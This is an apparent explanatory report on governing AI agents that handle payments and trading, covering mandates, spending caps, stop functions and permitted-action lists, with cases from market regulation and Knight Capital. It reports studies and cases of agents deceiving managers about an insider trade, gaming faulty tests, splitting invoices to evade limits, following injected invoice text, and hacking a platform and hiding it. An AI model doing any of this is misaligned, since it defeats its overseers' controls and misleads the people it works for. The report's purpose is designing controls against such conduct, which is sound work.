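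Suppose each of an agent's actions does work that would take a skilled person five minutes, and a reviewer needs two minutes to approve it. A one-hour task has 12 actions and needs 24 minutes of approvals, which a reviewer can fit in between other jobs. A 40-hour task has 480 actions and needs 16 hours of approvals. Agents typically work several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the agent would spend most of its time waiting for approval. Later actions would also take more than two minutes to review, because nobody can judge action 400 without knowing what the agent found in the first 399. If the horizon kept doubling at the same rate for another year, both it and the number of approvals would grow about tenfold.

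Firms should not conclude that they can leave an agent alone with a week's work. A model fails half the tasks at its horizon, and METR's tasks come mostly from software, where success is easy to check. The horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

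Everyday work seems harder for agents than these tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times too long. Faisal reports that the actual horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He adds that when METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, a task that depends on judgement, its staff found none of the designs good enough to use.

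So agents can attempt jobs that are too long for step-by-step approval well before they can do those jobs reliably. The sensible response is to ask for fewer approvals and make each one more informative. In the accounts example, a person could approve the plan, then the list of discrepancies before the agent emails any supplier, and then the proposed corrections as a batch.

### How people already delegate

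Companies dealt with the burden of approvals long before AI, mainly by delegating signing authority. A board might let a clerk commit up to £1,000, a finance manager £25,000 and a finance director £250,000, and require two directors to sign above that. IMDA applies this idea to agents with a rule of thumb that people should not give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Under that rule, a clerk with a £1,000 limit could not authorise the treasury agent to release £4,000. IMDA also recommends that an agent's authority be narrow, limited in time and non-transferable, and that the organisation keep a record of who delegated it.

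Another old control requires one person to prepare a payment and a different person to release it. A fraud then needs two people, and an honest mistake has to get past both. The treasury agent has tools for both steps, so a company that lets it use them freely has removed a control that its clerks work under. The company can restore the control by taking away the agent's release tool. Bank of Singapore, OCBC's private bank, uses a similar split for documents. Its AI system drafts memos on the source of a customer's wealth, and designated staff validate and approve them.

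The person who releases the payment needs to look at the invoice and the supplier's record, because reading only the agent's summary means comparing the agent's work with itself. A second agent releasing payments is a weaker check than a person, particularly if both agents run on the same model, because they may misread an invoice in the same way.

The closest precedent for a mandate is the discretionary mandate in investment management. The client agrees objectives, permitted assets and limits with the manager, who then trades without seeking approval for each trade. The client reads regular reports and can end the mandate. In an advisory arrangement, the client instead approves each trade that the adviser suggests.

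Terminal 3, a data privacy firm in Hong Kong, gives an agent something like a mandate to run its monthly payroll, according to IMDA. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that states which employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the rules for expenses and a ceiling on the total bank transfer, set at the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks any action outside these terms. The credential's short life is probably its best feature, because the director has to review the terms again every month. A ceiling on the total cannot catch an error that overpays one employee and underpays another, so the payroll still needs checks on individual amounts.

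### Is an agent like a portfolio manager?

Ravi Menon, a former head of Singapore's central bank, compared AI agents with investment managers in a speech on 17 November 2026. He said that a family office, which manages one family's wealth, does not approve every trade by its outside manager, and asked why anyone would give an AI agent "looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager" (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). By this argument, people do not need to approve every trade, but an agent's limits should be at least as tight as a good manager's.

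The comparison is weakest on speed, which Menon himself raised as a source of new risk. A manager who misunderstood a mandate might place a few bad trades before someone noticed, but an agent that released one payment a second would make 3,600 in an hour. Monthly reports are a reasonable safeguard against a manager's mistakes but almost useless against an agent's, so an agent's mandate needs hourly or daily limits, which a manager's usually doesn't have.

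An agent can also make the same error for many clients at once. If 100 family offices have different managers, each with a 1% chance of misreading a certain kind of bond document, one office suffers on average. If all 100 use the same agent, there may instead be a 1% chance that they all suffer together. The average loss is the same, but the second case could empty a fund or disturb a market. No client can fix this through its own mandate, because each sees only its own account, but a bank that supplies the agent to all of them can do so by capping its agents' total activity.

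A human manager can lose a job, a bonus and a professional reputation, which discourages recklessness even where the mandate is vague. An agent has none of these to lose, and although the firm and its senior managers are still liable, they do not choose the individual trades. Clients therefore have to write down restrictions they might have left to a human manager's caution.

An agent has some advantages over a human manager. Software can check each of its actions against the mandate before the action takes effect, and record all of them. A client can also withdraw an agent's authority in seconds without paying out a notice period. Menon's comparison is best read as setting a maximum for the agent's freedom. An agent should start with lower limits and an earlier expiry date than a good manager would get, but it doesn't need a person to approve each trade.

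### A mandate for the treasury agent

The manufacturer's finance director might sign something like this, with amounts that are only illustrative.

| Term | What the mandate states |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay sterling invoices that match a purchase order, on time, from the current account |
| Tools | The agent may read balances, prepare and release payments, and email suppliers about their own invoices. It may not edit payee details or buy currency |
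| Payees | The 400 suppliers on file, except any whose bank details changed in the last 30 days |
| Limits | £10,000 a payment and £50,000 a week in total; a balance of at least £200,000; every payment dated at least two business days ahead |
| Outside the limits | The clerk approves payments above the £10,000 or £50,000 limits as a batch, with the invoices attached, and handles excluded suppliers personally |
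| Review | The clerk checks 20 random payments a month against the original invoices |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or immediately if anyone changes the agent's model or adds a tool |
| Changes | Only the finance director, in writing, and within their own signing authority |

The early expiry follows a proposal by Feng and colleagues for "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body certifies the highest level of autonomy allowed for an agent. A new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer then has to renew it. A company can apply the same rule to its own mandates without waiting for such a body to exist.

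The two-day rule gives the clerk at least one full business day to cancel a payment. With a one-day rule, the agent could release a payment at 4:55 p.m. on Monday, due Tuesday, and leave the clerk five minutes to cancel it. The company should also enforce the limits, including which tools the agent can use, in the software around the model. If they exist only in the agent's written instructions, the agent may misread them, or text in a malicious invoice may cause it to ignore them.

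Under this mandate the agent could release ten of the week's twenty £4,750 invoices, for a total of £47,500, and the clerk would approve the other ten together. Monday's invoice with the new account number would go to the clerk, because the agent could no longer change account details. Software can enforce most of these terms fairly easily, but the purpose is harder to enforce. If the agent paid a genuine £9,000 invoice six weeks early, it would stay within every numerical limit and would exceed its authority only because the purpose includes the words "on time".

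## Limits on amount, rate and reach

The treasury agent's mandate caps its payments at £10,000 each and £50,000 a week in total. These caps are action limits, which restrict the amounts, rate, counterparties or systems that an agent's actions may involve. Each kind reduces the damage from a different kind of failure. Action limits don't detect wrong payments, but they cap how much those payments can cost.

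| Limit | Example for the treasury agent | Failure it contains | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount per action | £10,000 a payment | A lost decimal point that turns £4,750.00 into £475,000 | Many small wrong payments |
| Total over a rolling period | £50,000 in any seven days | A long run of wrong payments | A single wrong payment below the cap |
| Actions per minute | Two payments a minute | A loop that keeps paying the same invoice | Slow, steady errors |
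| Permitted payees and markets | The 400 suppliers on file | Money sent to a stranger | A known supplier with a changed account number |
| Net exposure | If it could buy currency, at most €50,000 more than the company owes | Purchases that each look normal but add up | Large positions that offset each other on paper |

If the £50,000 cap applied to calendar weeks, the agent could pay out £50,000 on Friday and another £50,000 on Monday. A cap on any seven days in a row prevents this. Net exposure is the amount still at risk from a price change after offsetting positions cancel out. For example, a company that holds €80,000 and owes suppliers €50,000 has a net exposure of €30,000 to the euro.

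The strictest limit on reach is to give an agent no access to a system. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that FINRA's suggestions for 2027 include keeping brokers' AI agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems. A broker that followed this advice could let an agent draft a payment but not send it. A year earlier, FINRA advised brokers only to consider how to restrict an agent's behaviour.

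### Hard limits and soft limits

A hard limit blocks the action, while a soft limit gives a warning that someone can override. Automated trading has the most developed rules on both. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's securities markets authority, states that firms must have hard blocks on orders and strongly recommends soft ones. The soft block should trigger before the hard one to warn the trader. ESMA does not count a block as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it.

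ESMA recommends making a soft block take some effort to override, such as re-entering the order. This doesn't always work with people. In 2022, a Citigroup trader overrode warnings on a mistaken order that disrupted European markets. It would work even less well with an AI agent, which can resubmit a payment in a second. A soft block on an agent should therefore send its warning to a person and hold the payment until that person responds.

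FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes good practice for the people who release such orders. They follow written steps and record their reasons, and a supervisor separately checks whether those reasons were good enough. The report also criticises brokers that raised a limit for part of a day without making sure it went back down. A finance director could easily make the same mistake by raising the weekly cap to £150,000 for a busy December and forgetting to lower it afterwards. Software can prevent this by giving every increase an end date.

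### The rules for automated trading

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule covers brokers with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system, including those that give customers access. The EU's equivalent, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), covers investment firms that trade by algorithm. The SEC's rule is shorter and leaves more to the broker.

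| Control | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU Regulation 2017/589 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Reject orders outside appropriate price limits | Block or cancel orders outside set prices, singly and over a period |
| Size | Reject orders outside size limits, singly or over a short period | Set a maximum value and a maximum volume for an order |
| Total | Reject orders that would breach credit or capital thresholds for a customer or the broker | Set market and credit risk limits that reflect the firm's capital and risk tolerance |
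| Rate | Reject apparent duplicates; no explicit limit on messages | Limit messages to the market; switch off a strategy after a set number of repeats |
| Stop function | No explicit duty | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |
| Monitoring | Give surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades | Produce alerts within five seconds |

Both texts require firms to apply these limits before an order reaches the market. Neither gives a figure for price, size or rate, so each firm sets its own. FINRA found brokers whose limits were unreasonable for their business, and others that couldn't produce documents to justify theirs. The American rule requires the broker's chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply, which gives the executive a strong reason to care about them.

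The EU regulation also lets a firm send a blocked order, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the decision, and a designated person must authorise it. When a strategy reaches its limit on repeats, it stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

These rules probably cover some AI agents already. According to ESMA, a firm is trading by algorithm if a computer decides any part of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a trader approves every order. An agent that chose order prices for an EU investment firm would therefore need all the controls in the table's last column. ESMA also tells firms to take account of trading signals from generative AI when they set their limits.

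### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software error that lasted about 45 minutes. Knight then handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, and Rule 15c3-5 had applied to it for about a year. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure.

Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to trading venues. In late July, Knight installed new software on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. The new software reused an old switch. On the missed server, that switch still activated code Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the code.

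When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders for customer orders it had already filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own in another 74, which it would have to buy back.

Knight's unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. If the position grew at a steady rate, it passed $2 million within the first second. The screen staff used to watch positions did not show the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened, but the router kept trading.

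Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, but this activated the old code on those servers too. Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails that identified the error, but staff did not normally read emails of that type.

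Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) said the case was the first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so the loss was a much stronger reason to connect the limit.

Knight's positions also show why a firm should limit gross exposure as well as net. Its $3.5 billion of purchases and $3.15 billion of sales came to only $350 million net, but $6.65 billion gross. Because the purchases and sales were in different stocks, Knight could lose money on both.

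### How much an agent can lose before it stops

A firm can work out the most that an agent could lose before anyone stops it. Suppose the agent can make at most r payments an hour of at most a pounds each, and t hours pass between its first wrong payment and the moment it stops. It can make at most r × t payments in that time, so it can pay out at most r × a × t. If a separate cap, C, limits the total it may pay over the period, the loss cannot exceed C either. The bound is the smaller of the two:

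**maximum loss = min(C, r × a × t)**

Suppose the manufacturer's parent group limits its agent to 100 payments an hour of up to £10,000 each. If someone notices a fault after half an hour and stops the agent at once, the group can lose 100 × £10,000 × 0.5, or £500,000, unless a period cap stops the agent first. The manufacturer's own cap of £50,000 a week would stop it after five payments of that size, which take three minutes at the maximum rate.

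This cap would be too low for the group, whose payments below £10,000 average £600 and total about £1.2 million a day. At 100 payments an hour, its normal flow is about £60,000 an hour. A rolling cap of £150,000 an hour would leave room for busy periods and still greatly reduce the possible loss.

| Time until the agent stops | No period cap | Cap of £150,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | About £83,000 | About £83,000 |
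| 30 minutes | £500,000 | £150,000 |
| 8 hours, overnight | £8 million | £1.2 million |

An hourly cap limits the loss in each hour, so over eight hours the agent could reach it eight times. A daily cap would help less than it seems, because it has to be at least £1.2 million to let through a normal day's payments. Caps therefore work best against fast errors, and a person or an automatic alarm has to notice a fault that lasts all night.

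The time in the formula has to run until the agent stops. Knight's staff saw the problem almost immediately, but the router ran for about 45 minutes. The formula also works only if a wrong transaction can lose no more than its amount. This is true of payments but not of every trade, since someone who sells borrowed shares can lose more than the sale price if the shares rise far enough.

The bank balance is also a limit. If the manufacturer's current account holds £312,000 and has no overdraft, the agent can't lose £500,000 from it. A company can set this limit deliberately by giving the agent its own account and topping it up with enough for a week's payments at a time. The bank then enforces the cap, even if the company's own software fails. However, a large legitimate payment may fail because the money is in another account.

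### Payments that add up

If the agent receives a £40,000 invoice, the £10,000 limit blocks the payment. But the agent could pay the invoice in five parts of £8,000, each below the limit, and the total would still be below the weekly cap. It could do this without any bad intent, because splitting the payment is an obvious way to meet its goal of paying invoices on time.

Trading firms have the same problem, because they routinely split large orders into small ones. ESMA expects them to apply limits to the original order as well as to its parts, and to check that the running total of the parts doesn't exceed the original. It also says traders should not be able to get round a hard block by splitting the order. A company can do the same by applying the £10,000 limit to the whole invoice, so that splitting the payment doesn't avoid the limit.

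A dishonest supplier could then split the invoice into smaller ones, so the company also needs a weekly limit for each supplier. This will block some legitimate payments. A supplier that sends four £3,000 invoices in a week would exceed a £10,000 limit, and a clerk would have to release the fourth payment. The company could set higher limits for its regular large suppliers, but a fraudster who took over one of those accounts could then steal more.

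Several agents can also break a firm's limit together even if each keeps to its own limit. Suppose agents for two subsidiaries pay from one account that holds £312,000, and each must leave at least £200,000 in it. Both check the balance at 9 a.m., and each calculates that it can spend £112,000. If both do so, the account falls to £88,000. FINRA found a similar weakness at brokers that relied on separate control systems without checking the total. They missed, for example, excessive messages that a customer spread across different connections.

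The remedy is a single counter, shared by all the agents, that sets aside the money for each payment before the agent releases it. The EU regulation similarly makes firms count every order towards their limits as soon as they send it. Knight's position limits, by contrast, left out unfilled orders. The treasury agent needs the same protection even when it works alone, because it dates payments at least two days ahead and the balance doesn't fall until they go out.

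A shared counter can block legitimate payments too. One subsidiary's agent might use up the shared limit on invoices that could have waited, leaving another subsidiary unable to pay wages that day. The group can reserve part of the total for urgent payments, but that leaves less for other payments. If the counter breaks down, every agent has to stop.

### Harm that has no price

An agent spends nothing when it changes a supplier's account number, so the change doesn't count towards any spending limit. If a fraudster requested the change, the next £9,000 payment goes to the fraudster and passes every check on its amount. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) says that an agent using a company card can likewise stay within the spending limit and still exceed its purchasing authority. For example, an agent with permission to buy printer paper could buy a £400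 chair on a card with a £500 limit.

Such actions need limits in other units. A company could allow two changes to payee details a day, or let the agent send emails only to addresses already on file. It could also stop the agent from paying a supplier for a period after the supplier's details change, as the treasury agent's mandate does for 30 days. If 24 suppliers changed banks in a year, about two would be excluded at any time, and the clerk would handle their payments. This adds little work and blocks one of the easiest ways to steal from the company.

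FINRA's suggestion of keeping agents out of payment systems altogether would take much more staff time, because people would have to check and release all of the parent group's 2,000 payments a day. It may still be the best choice for a firm with few payments or very large ones.

### How tight a limit should be

A rough calculation can show whether a limit is worth the legitimate business it delays. The group's £10,000 limit sends about 60 payments a day to a reviewer, or 1,260 in a month of 21 working days. If each takes two minutes to check and one payment a month is wrong, the reviewer spends 42 hours finding one error, which costs £1,050 at £25 an hour. The payments average £40,000, so the limit is well worth having, provided the reviewer catches the error.

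If the group lowered the limit so that the reviewer also saw payments of around £600, and these had the same error rate, finding one error would still cost £1,050 but would save only £600. The group would do better to let those payments through, cap their total and check a sample for repeated mistakes. This calculation leaves out the cost of delay, which may be serious if a supplier holds back materials until it is paid.

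Firms need records to base this calculation on actual figures. ESMA expects trading firms to count how often each limit triggers and to use those counts when they revise the limit. A limit that never triggers may be too high to contain anything, while one that blocks legitimate payments every day creates pressure to raise it.

### What a stop leaves behind

A stop function immediately halts an agent and cancels its pending actions. Switching off the agent's software only halts the agent. If the treasury agent has already scheduled £45,000 of payments for next Tuesday, the bank will send them whether or not the agent is still running. The stop function therefore has to cancel those payments at the bank before the deadline at the end of Monday.

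A kill switch can't recall money that has already been sent. The EU's version likewise covers only unexecuted orders. When Knight Capital stopped sending orders, it still had $6.65 billion of unwanted positions.

Stopping an agent between two steps can cause problems. If someone stops it after it has moved £80,000 from a savings account to cover wages but before it pays them, the money is in the right account but the staff go unpaid. If the agent is stopped after paying an invoice but before marking it as paid, it will pay the invoice again when the company restarts it. The company can prevent the second payment by giving each invoice a unique reference and having its software block repeat payments with the same reference.

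Stopping a trading agent partway through a job can leave a firm exposed to price changes. A bank's agent might buy €1 million of bonds and then sell bond futures, contracts that earn their seller money if bond prices fall, to protect the bank against a loss. If the bank stops the agent after the first step, it holds the bonds without the protection, and a 2% fall in their price would cost it €20,000. It is safer for a person, or a simple program written in advance, to close the position than for the agent to finish the job. Finishing the job would also remove the risk, but the bank would have to trust an agent that someone has just stopped for misbehaving.

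The EU regulation requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, to have another way to manage the orders and positions it leaves behind, and to test these plans every year. A company with a treasury agent could do much the same with an up-to-date list of unfinished tasks and a clerk who knows how to complete or reverse each one.

Someone also has to be willing to use the stop function. Almazora reports that FINRA's suggested practices include clear shutdown authority, which could have helped Knight's staff. A clerk who fears blame for late wages may wait too long to stop the agent, so the company should name the people who can stop it and make clear that they won't be punished for a false alarm. At least one of them should be available whenever the agent is running.

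The company must also know which pending payments came from the agent. EU trading firms must know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for every order. If the treasury agent and the payroll clerk share a bank login, the company may have to cancel everyone's wage payments to stop one bad payment.

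## Why a list of permitted actions goes out of date

The treasury agent's mandate lets it read balances, prepare and release payments, and email suppliers about their own invoices. This is a permitted-action list, a fixed list of what the agent may do, with software refusing everything else. Most firms will rightly start with such a list. But it specifies tools, while the company cares about what the agent can cause by using them.

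### What a list does well

A finance director can read a list of permitted actions in a minute and sign it. An auditor can compare it with the agent's log and find any action outside it, without guessing what the agent was trying to do. The list is also safer by default than a list of forbidden actions. If the agent's supplier adds a tool for borrowing money, the agent can't use it until someone puts it on the permitted list. With a list of forbidden actions, the agent could borrow until somebody noticed. Software can also enforce the permitted list, which IMDA prefers to relying on a prompt.

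Lists work best when each entry has one predictable effect. Before Dayos let its agent resolve IT requests alone, it scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Scoring by type works because a request such as a password reset nearly always has the same effect, but few of the treasury agent's tools are limited to one effect.

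### One tool can do many things

The finance team gave the agent a "send email" tool intending it to tell suppliers that payment was coming. The agent can use the same tool to accept a price increase or confirm that a faulty delivery arrived in good condition. If the company's bank acts on emailed requests, an agent with a £10,000 limit on its payment release tool could email the bank to request a £100,000 payment. The limit would not apply because the agent never used the release tool.

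The mandate narrows the entry to emails to suppliers about their own invoices. Software can easily check the address and block emails to the bank. Checking what an email is about is harder, because "We accept your new price of £4.20 a box" is arguably about an invoice, yet it could bind the company for a year. The company could replace the tool with one that sends only three fixed messages, but a clerk would then have to write all the others.

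The same problem arises in trading, where the reason for an action can make it illegal. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn tested this in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023). They gave GPT-4 the role of a stock trader at a simulated firm that was under pressure to perform. The model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but when it received an inside tip about a merger, it bought the shares in most runs and then usually gave its manager a different reason for the trade. Newer models may behave better, but a list of permitted actions could not have blocked the trade, because a trading agent has to be allowed to buy shares.

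### Permitted steps combine

An agent that can edit payee details and release payments can pay almost any account in two steps, so the mandate excludes the editing tool. That combination was spotted because it is short. Longer ones are much harder to find, since an agent with *k* tools can call them in *kⁿ* sequences of *n* steps.

| Tools | Two-step sequences | Six-step sequences |
|---|---|---|
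| 4, under the mandate | 16 | 4,096 |
| 6, the agent's full set | 36 | 46,656 |
| 12, if the company doubles the set | 144 | 2,985,984 |
| 13, after one more addition | 169 | 4,826,809 |

A person could examine all 144 pairs in about a day, at three minutes each, and would find the edit followed by the payment. Examining the 2,985,984 six-step sequences at one minute each would take about 28 working years. These figures ignore the inputs, so they count a payment to a supplier and a payment to a thief as the same step. But nearly all the sequences are harmless, such as reading the balance six times, and the company doesn't need to read them all if a program can check whether any of them is harmful.

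*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models access control as a table. Each row is a user or program, each column is something it might use, such as a file, and each cell lists the row's rights over the column. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command first checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or removes rows and columns. The paper examines whether a program can always determine, from a given starting table, if any sequence of these commands could give someone a right they should not have.

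They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every such system. The commands can imitate any computer program, using the table as its memory, so someone can build a system in which a right leaks exactly when the imitated program finishes. An algorithm that could always predict the leak could also predict whether any program will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

The manufacturer's system may still be safe, and it may be possible to check. Harrison and colleagues pointed out that people may be able to prove a particular system safe, or find an algorithm for a whole class of systems. They gave one for systems in which each command makes a single change, though they admitted that such systems are not very realistic. Tripunitara and Li later corrected an error in a proof about those simple systems, but the general undecidability result stands. The question remains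 undecidable even in systems whose commands can never remove anything, according to *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, lecture notes from Purdue University.

The difficulty largely disappears if nobody can create new rows or columns. Suppose the manufacturer has five users and agents, ten records and three kinds of right. The table has 5 × 10 × 3 = 150 possible entries. If the commands only add rights, a program can apply every command that works, add the resulting rights and repeat until nothing changes. It can add at most 150 rights, so a laptop would need well under a second to find every right the agent could gain. If commands can also delete rights, there are up to 2¹⁵⁰ possible tables, which is finite but may be far too many to search.

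A company can therefore make its agent much easier to check by preventing it from creating payees, accounts or other agents. The check would cover only the rights the agent could gain, not how it uses the rights it already has, such as by paying a genuine invoice six weeks early.

### Browsers and code

Suppose the finance team adds a web browser so that the agent can download invoices from suppliers' websites. IMDA notes that an agent with a browser can do anything a person could do by clicking and typing. If the machine has saved the company's bank login, the agent can make a payment on the bank's website. "Use the browser" is a single entry on the list, but nobody could write down everything it allows, because that depends on what every website offers that day.

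The company could restrict the browser to the 30 supplier websites it needs. This would help a lot, although some of those sites will have a button for reordering goods.

A tool that runs code is just as general, but a firm can contain it more easily by running the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the network or to other files. The agent can then add up invoices but can't send anything to anyone. The sandbox provides the protection, and listing the tool as permitted adds almost nothing. IMDA advises organisations not to deploy OpenClaw, an open-source agent with permissive default settings, in systems that handle financial transactions unless they modify it first.

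### The system changes but the list does not

A list can become wrong without anyone editing it. Imagine that three things happen to the manufacturer in the spring:

- In March the bank updates its payment service, and the release tool can now pay foreign accounts.
- In April the agent's supplier switches to a newer AI model, which takes "on time" to mean as soon as an invoice arrives.
- In May a packaging supplier connects its inbox to its ordering system, so any email that mentions a quantity creates an order.

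After May, the agent can use its email tool to buy cardboard. The mandate expires if anyone changes the model or adds a tool, so the company would have to approve the agent again in April. The other two changes wouldn't trigger that clause, and the company might never hear about the change to the supplier's inbox.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a real case of this kind at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output from a compiler, a program that translates code. Tymshare later wanted the compiler to record statistics, so it gave the compiler permission to write to any file in the compiler's own directory. That directory also held the company's billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

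The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy concludes that it became wrong when Tymshare added the permission. To foresee this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Tymshare's rules for opening files also kept growing. Each new permission created security holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke programs that people legitimately used. The last time Hardy wrote the rules down, they contained 14 "ands" and "ors". A list for an AI agent can easily grow the same way, as staff add an exception after each mistake and another after each complaint about a blocked payment.

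IMDA identifies a similar weakness in current authorisation systems, which usually set permissions in advance even though agents in complex settings need permissions that change with context and risk. A release tool might be safe on an ordinary day but unsafe the day after a fraudster breaks into a supplier's email account.

### Text that redirects the agent

An AI model receives both its instructions and its data as text, and it can mistake words in an invoice, an email or a web page for an instruction from the company. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The agent may then pay a false invoice, or include the company's bank balance in an email to a supplier on file. A list of permitted actions does not help much, because the agent uses only tools it is permitted to use.

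Hardy's diagnosis of the compiler applies here too. The compiler had authority from both Tymshare and the customer who ran it, and it could not keep the two apart. It used Tymshare's authority to write to a file the customer had chosen. Similarly, the treasury agent has the company's authority to pay, but it may take the account number from a document that a supplier or a fraudster wrote.

Hardy proposed using capabilities, which are references that both identify a thing and grant permission to use it. The compiler would have one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

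The manufacturer can do something similar for payments. Its finance system could give the agent a token for each of the 400 suppliers on file and store the matching account numbers where the agent can't change them. The agent would pay "supplier 217", and an account number on an invoice would have no effect. This wouldn't check whether the company owes the money. If someone submitted a false invoice in a real supplier's name, the agent would still pay that supplier, who might not return the money.

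IMDA recommends finding the remaining weak points by mapping how untrusted data can move through a system. For the treasury agent, the map would show that text from an invoice can still influence a payment's amount and date, and the wording of emails.

### When the agent meets a refusal

If software refuses a payment script's request, the script usually stops or retries, whereas an agent given the same refusal may plan another way to reach its goal. This is often useful, for example when a supplier's website is down and the agent finds the invoice in an email.

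A workaround is less useful when the refusal was deliberate. Suppose a £12,000 invoice is due on Friday, the limit is £10,000, and the clerk who could approve the payment is away until Monday. The agent could email the supplier to ask for two £6,000 invoices instead, then pay both. The list permits emailing a supplier about its invoice and making payments below the limit, so the agent would have taken only permitted actions, but the company would have lost its control over large payments.

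Economists have long studied why written terms leave such gaps. Nobody can write a complete contract, one that specifies what each party must do in every possible situation, because people can't foresee every situation and describing them all would cost too much. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) that the goals people give to AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons. If a robot's reward depends only on how many boxes it carries, it has no reason to avoid a vase that someone puts in its path. A human worker would walk round the vase even though the employment contract doesn't mention vases, because law, custom and common sense fill in the missing terms.

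By this argument, careless drafting is not the only cause of gaps in a permitted-action list, and a longer list will have gaps too. The comparison is partly out of date because current language models know a great deal about law and custom. The treasury agent could probably explain why splitting the invoice defeats the purpose of the limit, but it might split the invoice anyway.

### Experiments on agents that break rules

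The most detailed recent evidence comes from programming. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write code that passed a set of tests, one of which was faulty. Correct code would fail the faulty test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to get past it. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the fault. The main results came mostly from one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models:

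| Situation | Agents that cheated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| In a team, with no earlier work to read | 33% | 7% when working alone |
| After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% | 4% after seeing only honest work |
| On a new problem, after seeing an accepted cheat on the first | 70% | 32% if there was no earlier work to read on the first |
| In networks of 256 agents, with a cheating neighbour | 44% | 2% without one |

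One sentence in the instructions explained much of the cheating in new teams. It told agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 teammates without it. A company could easily write something similar, such as "the system releases payments below £10,000 automatically", and an agent might take it as permission to make payments smaller.

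Rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat works partly as permission and partly as a demonstration of the method, which a rejected cheat still provides.

Warnings worked better, especially early ones. When one agent in a team cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 others cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

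The results do not transfer directly to payments, because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments the researcher planted the first cheat. The effect also varied a lot. On a second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A company may therefore avoid much of the problem by choosing its model carefully, although one good result on one kind of task does not guarantee this.

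The experiments are still a useful warning for the manufacturer's parent group, whose agents might read each other's payment records to learn how to handle unusual invoices. If one agent splits an invoice and the record marks both halves as paid, the others may learn to split invoices too. The group should keep a full record for its staff but hide workarounds from the agents, including workarounds that the software refused. It should also test each agent while it can see other agents' work, because an agent that behaves well alone may misbehave in a team.

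Agents have also broken rules outside experiments. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 and sometimes tried to hide what they had done. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called it "a warning shot".

### Microsoft's draft rule on failing a task

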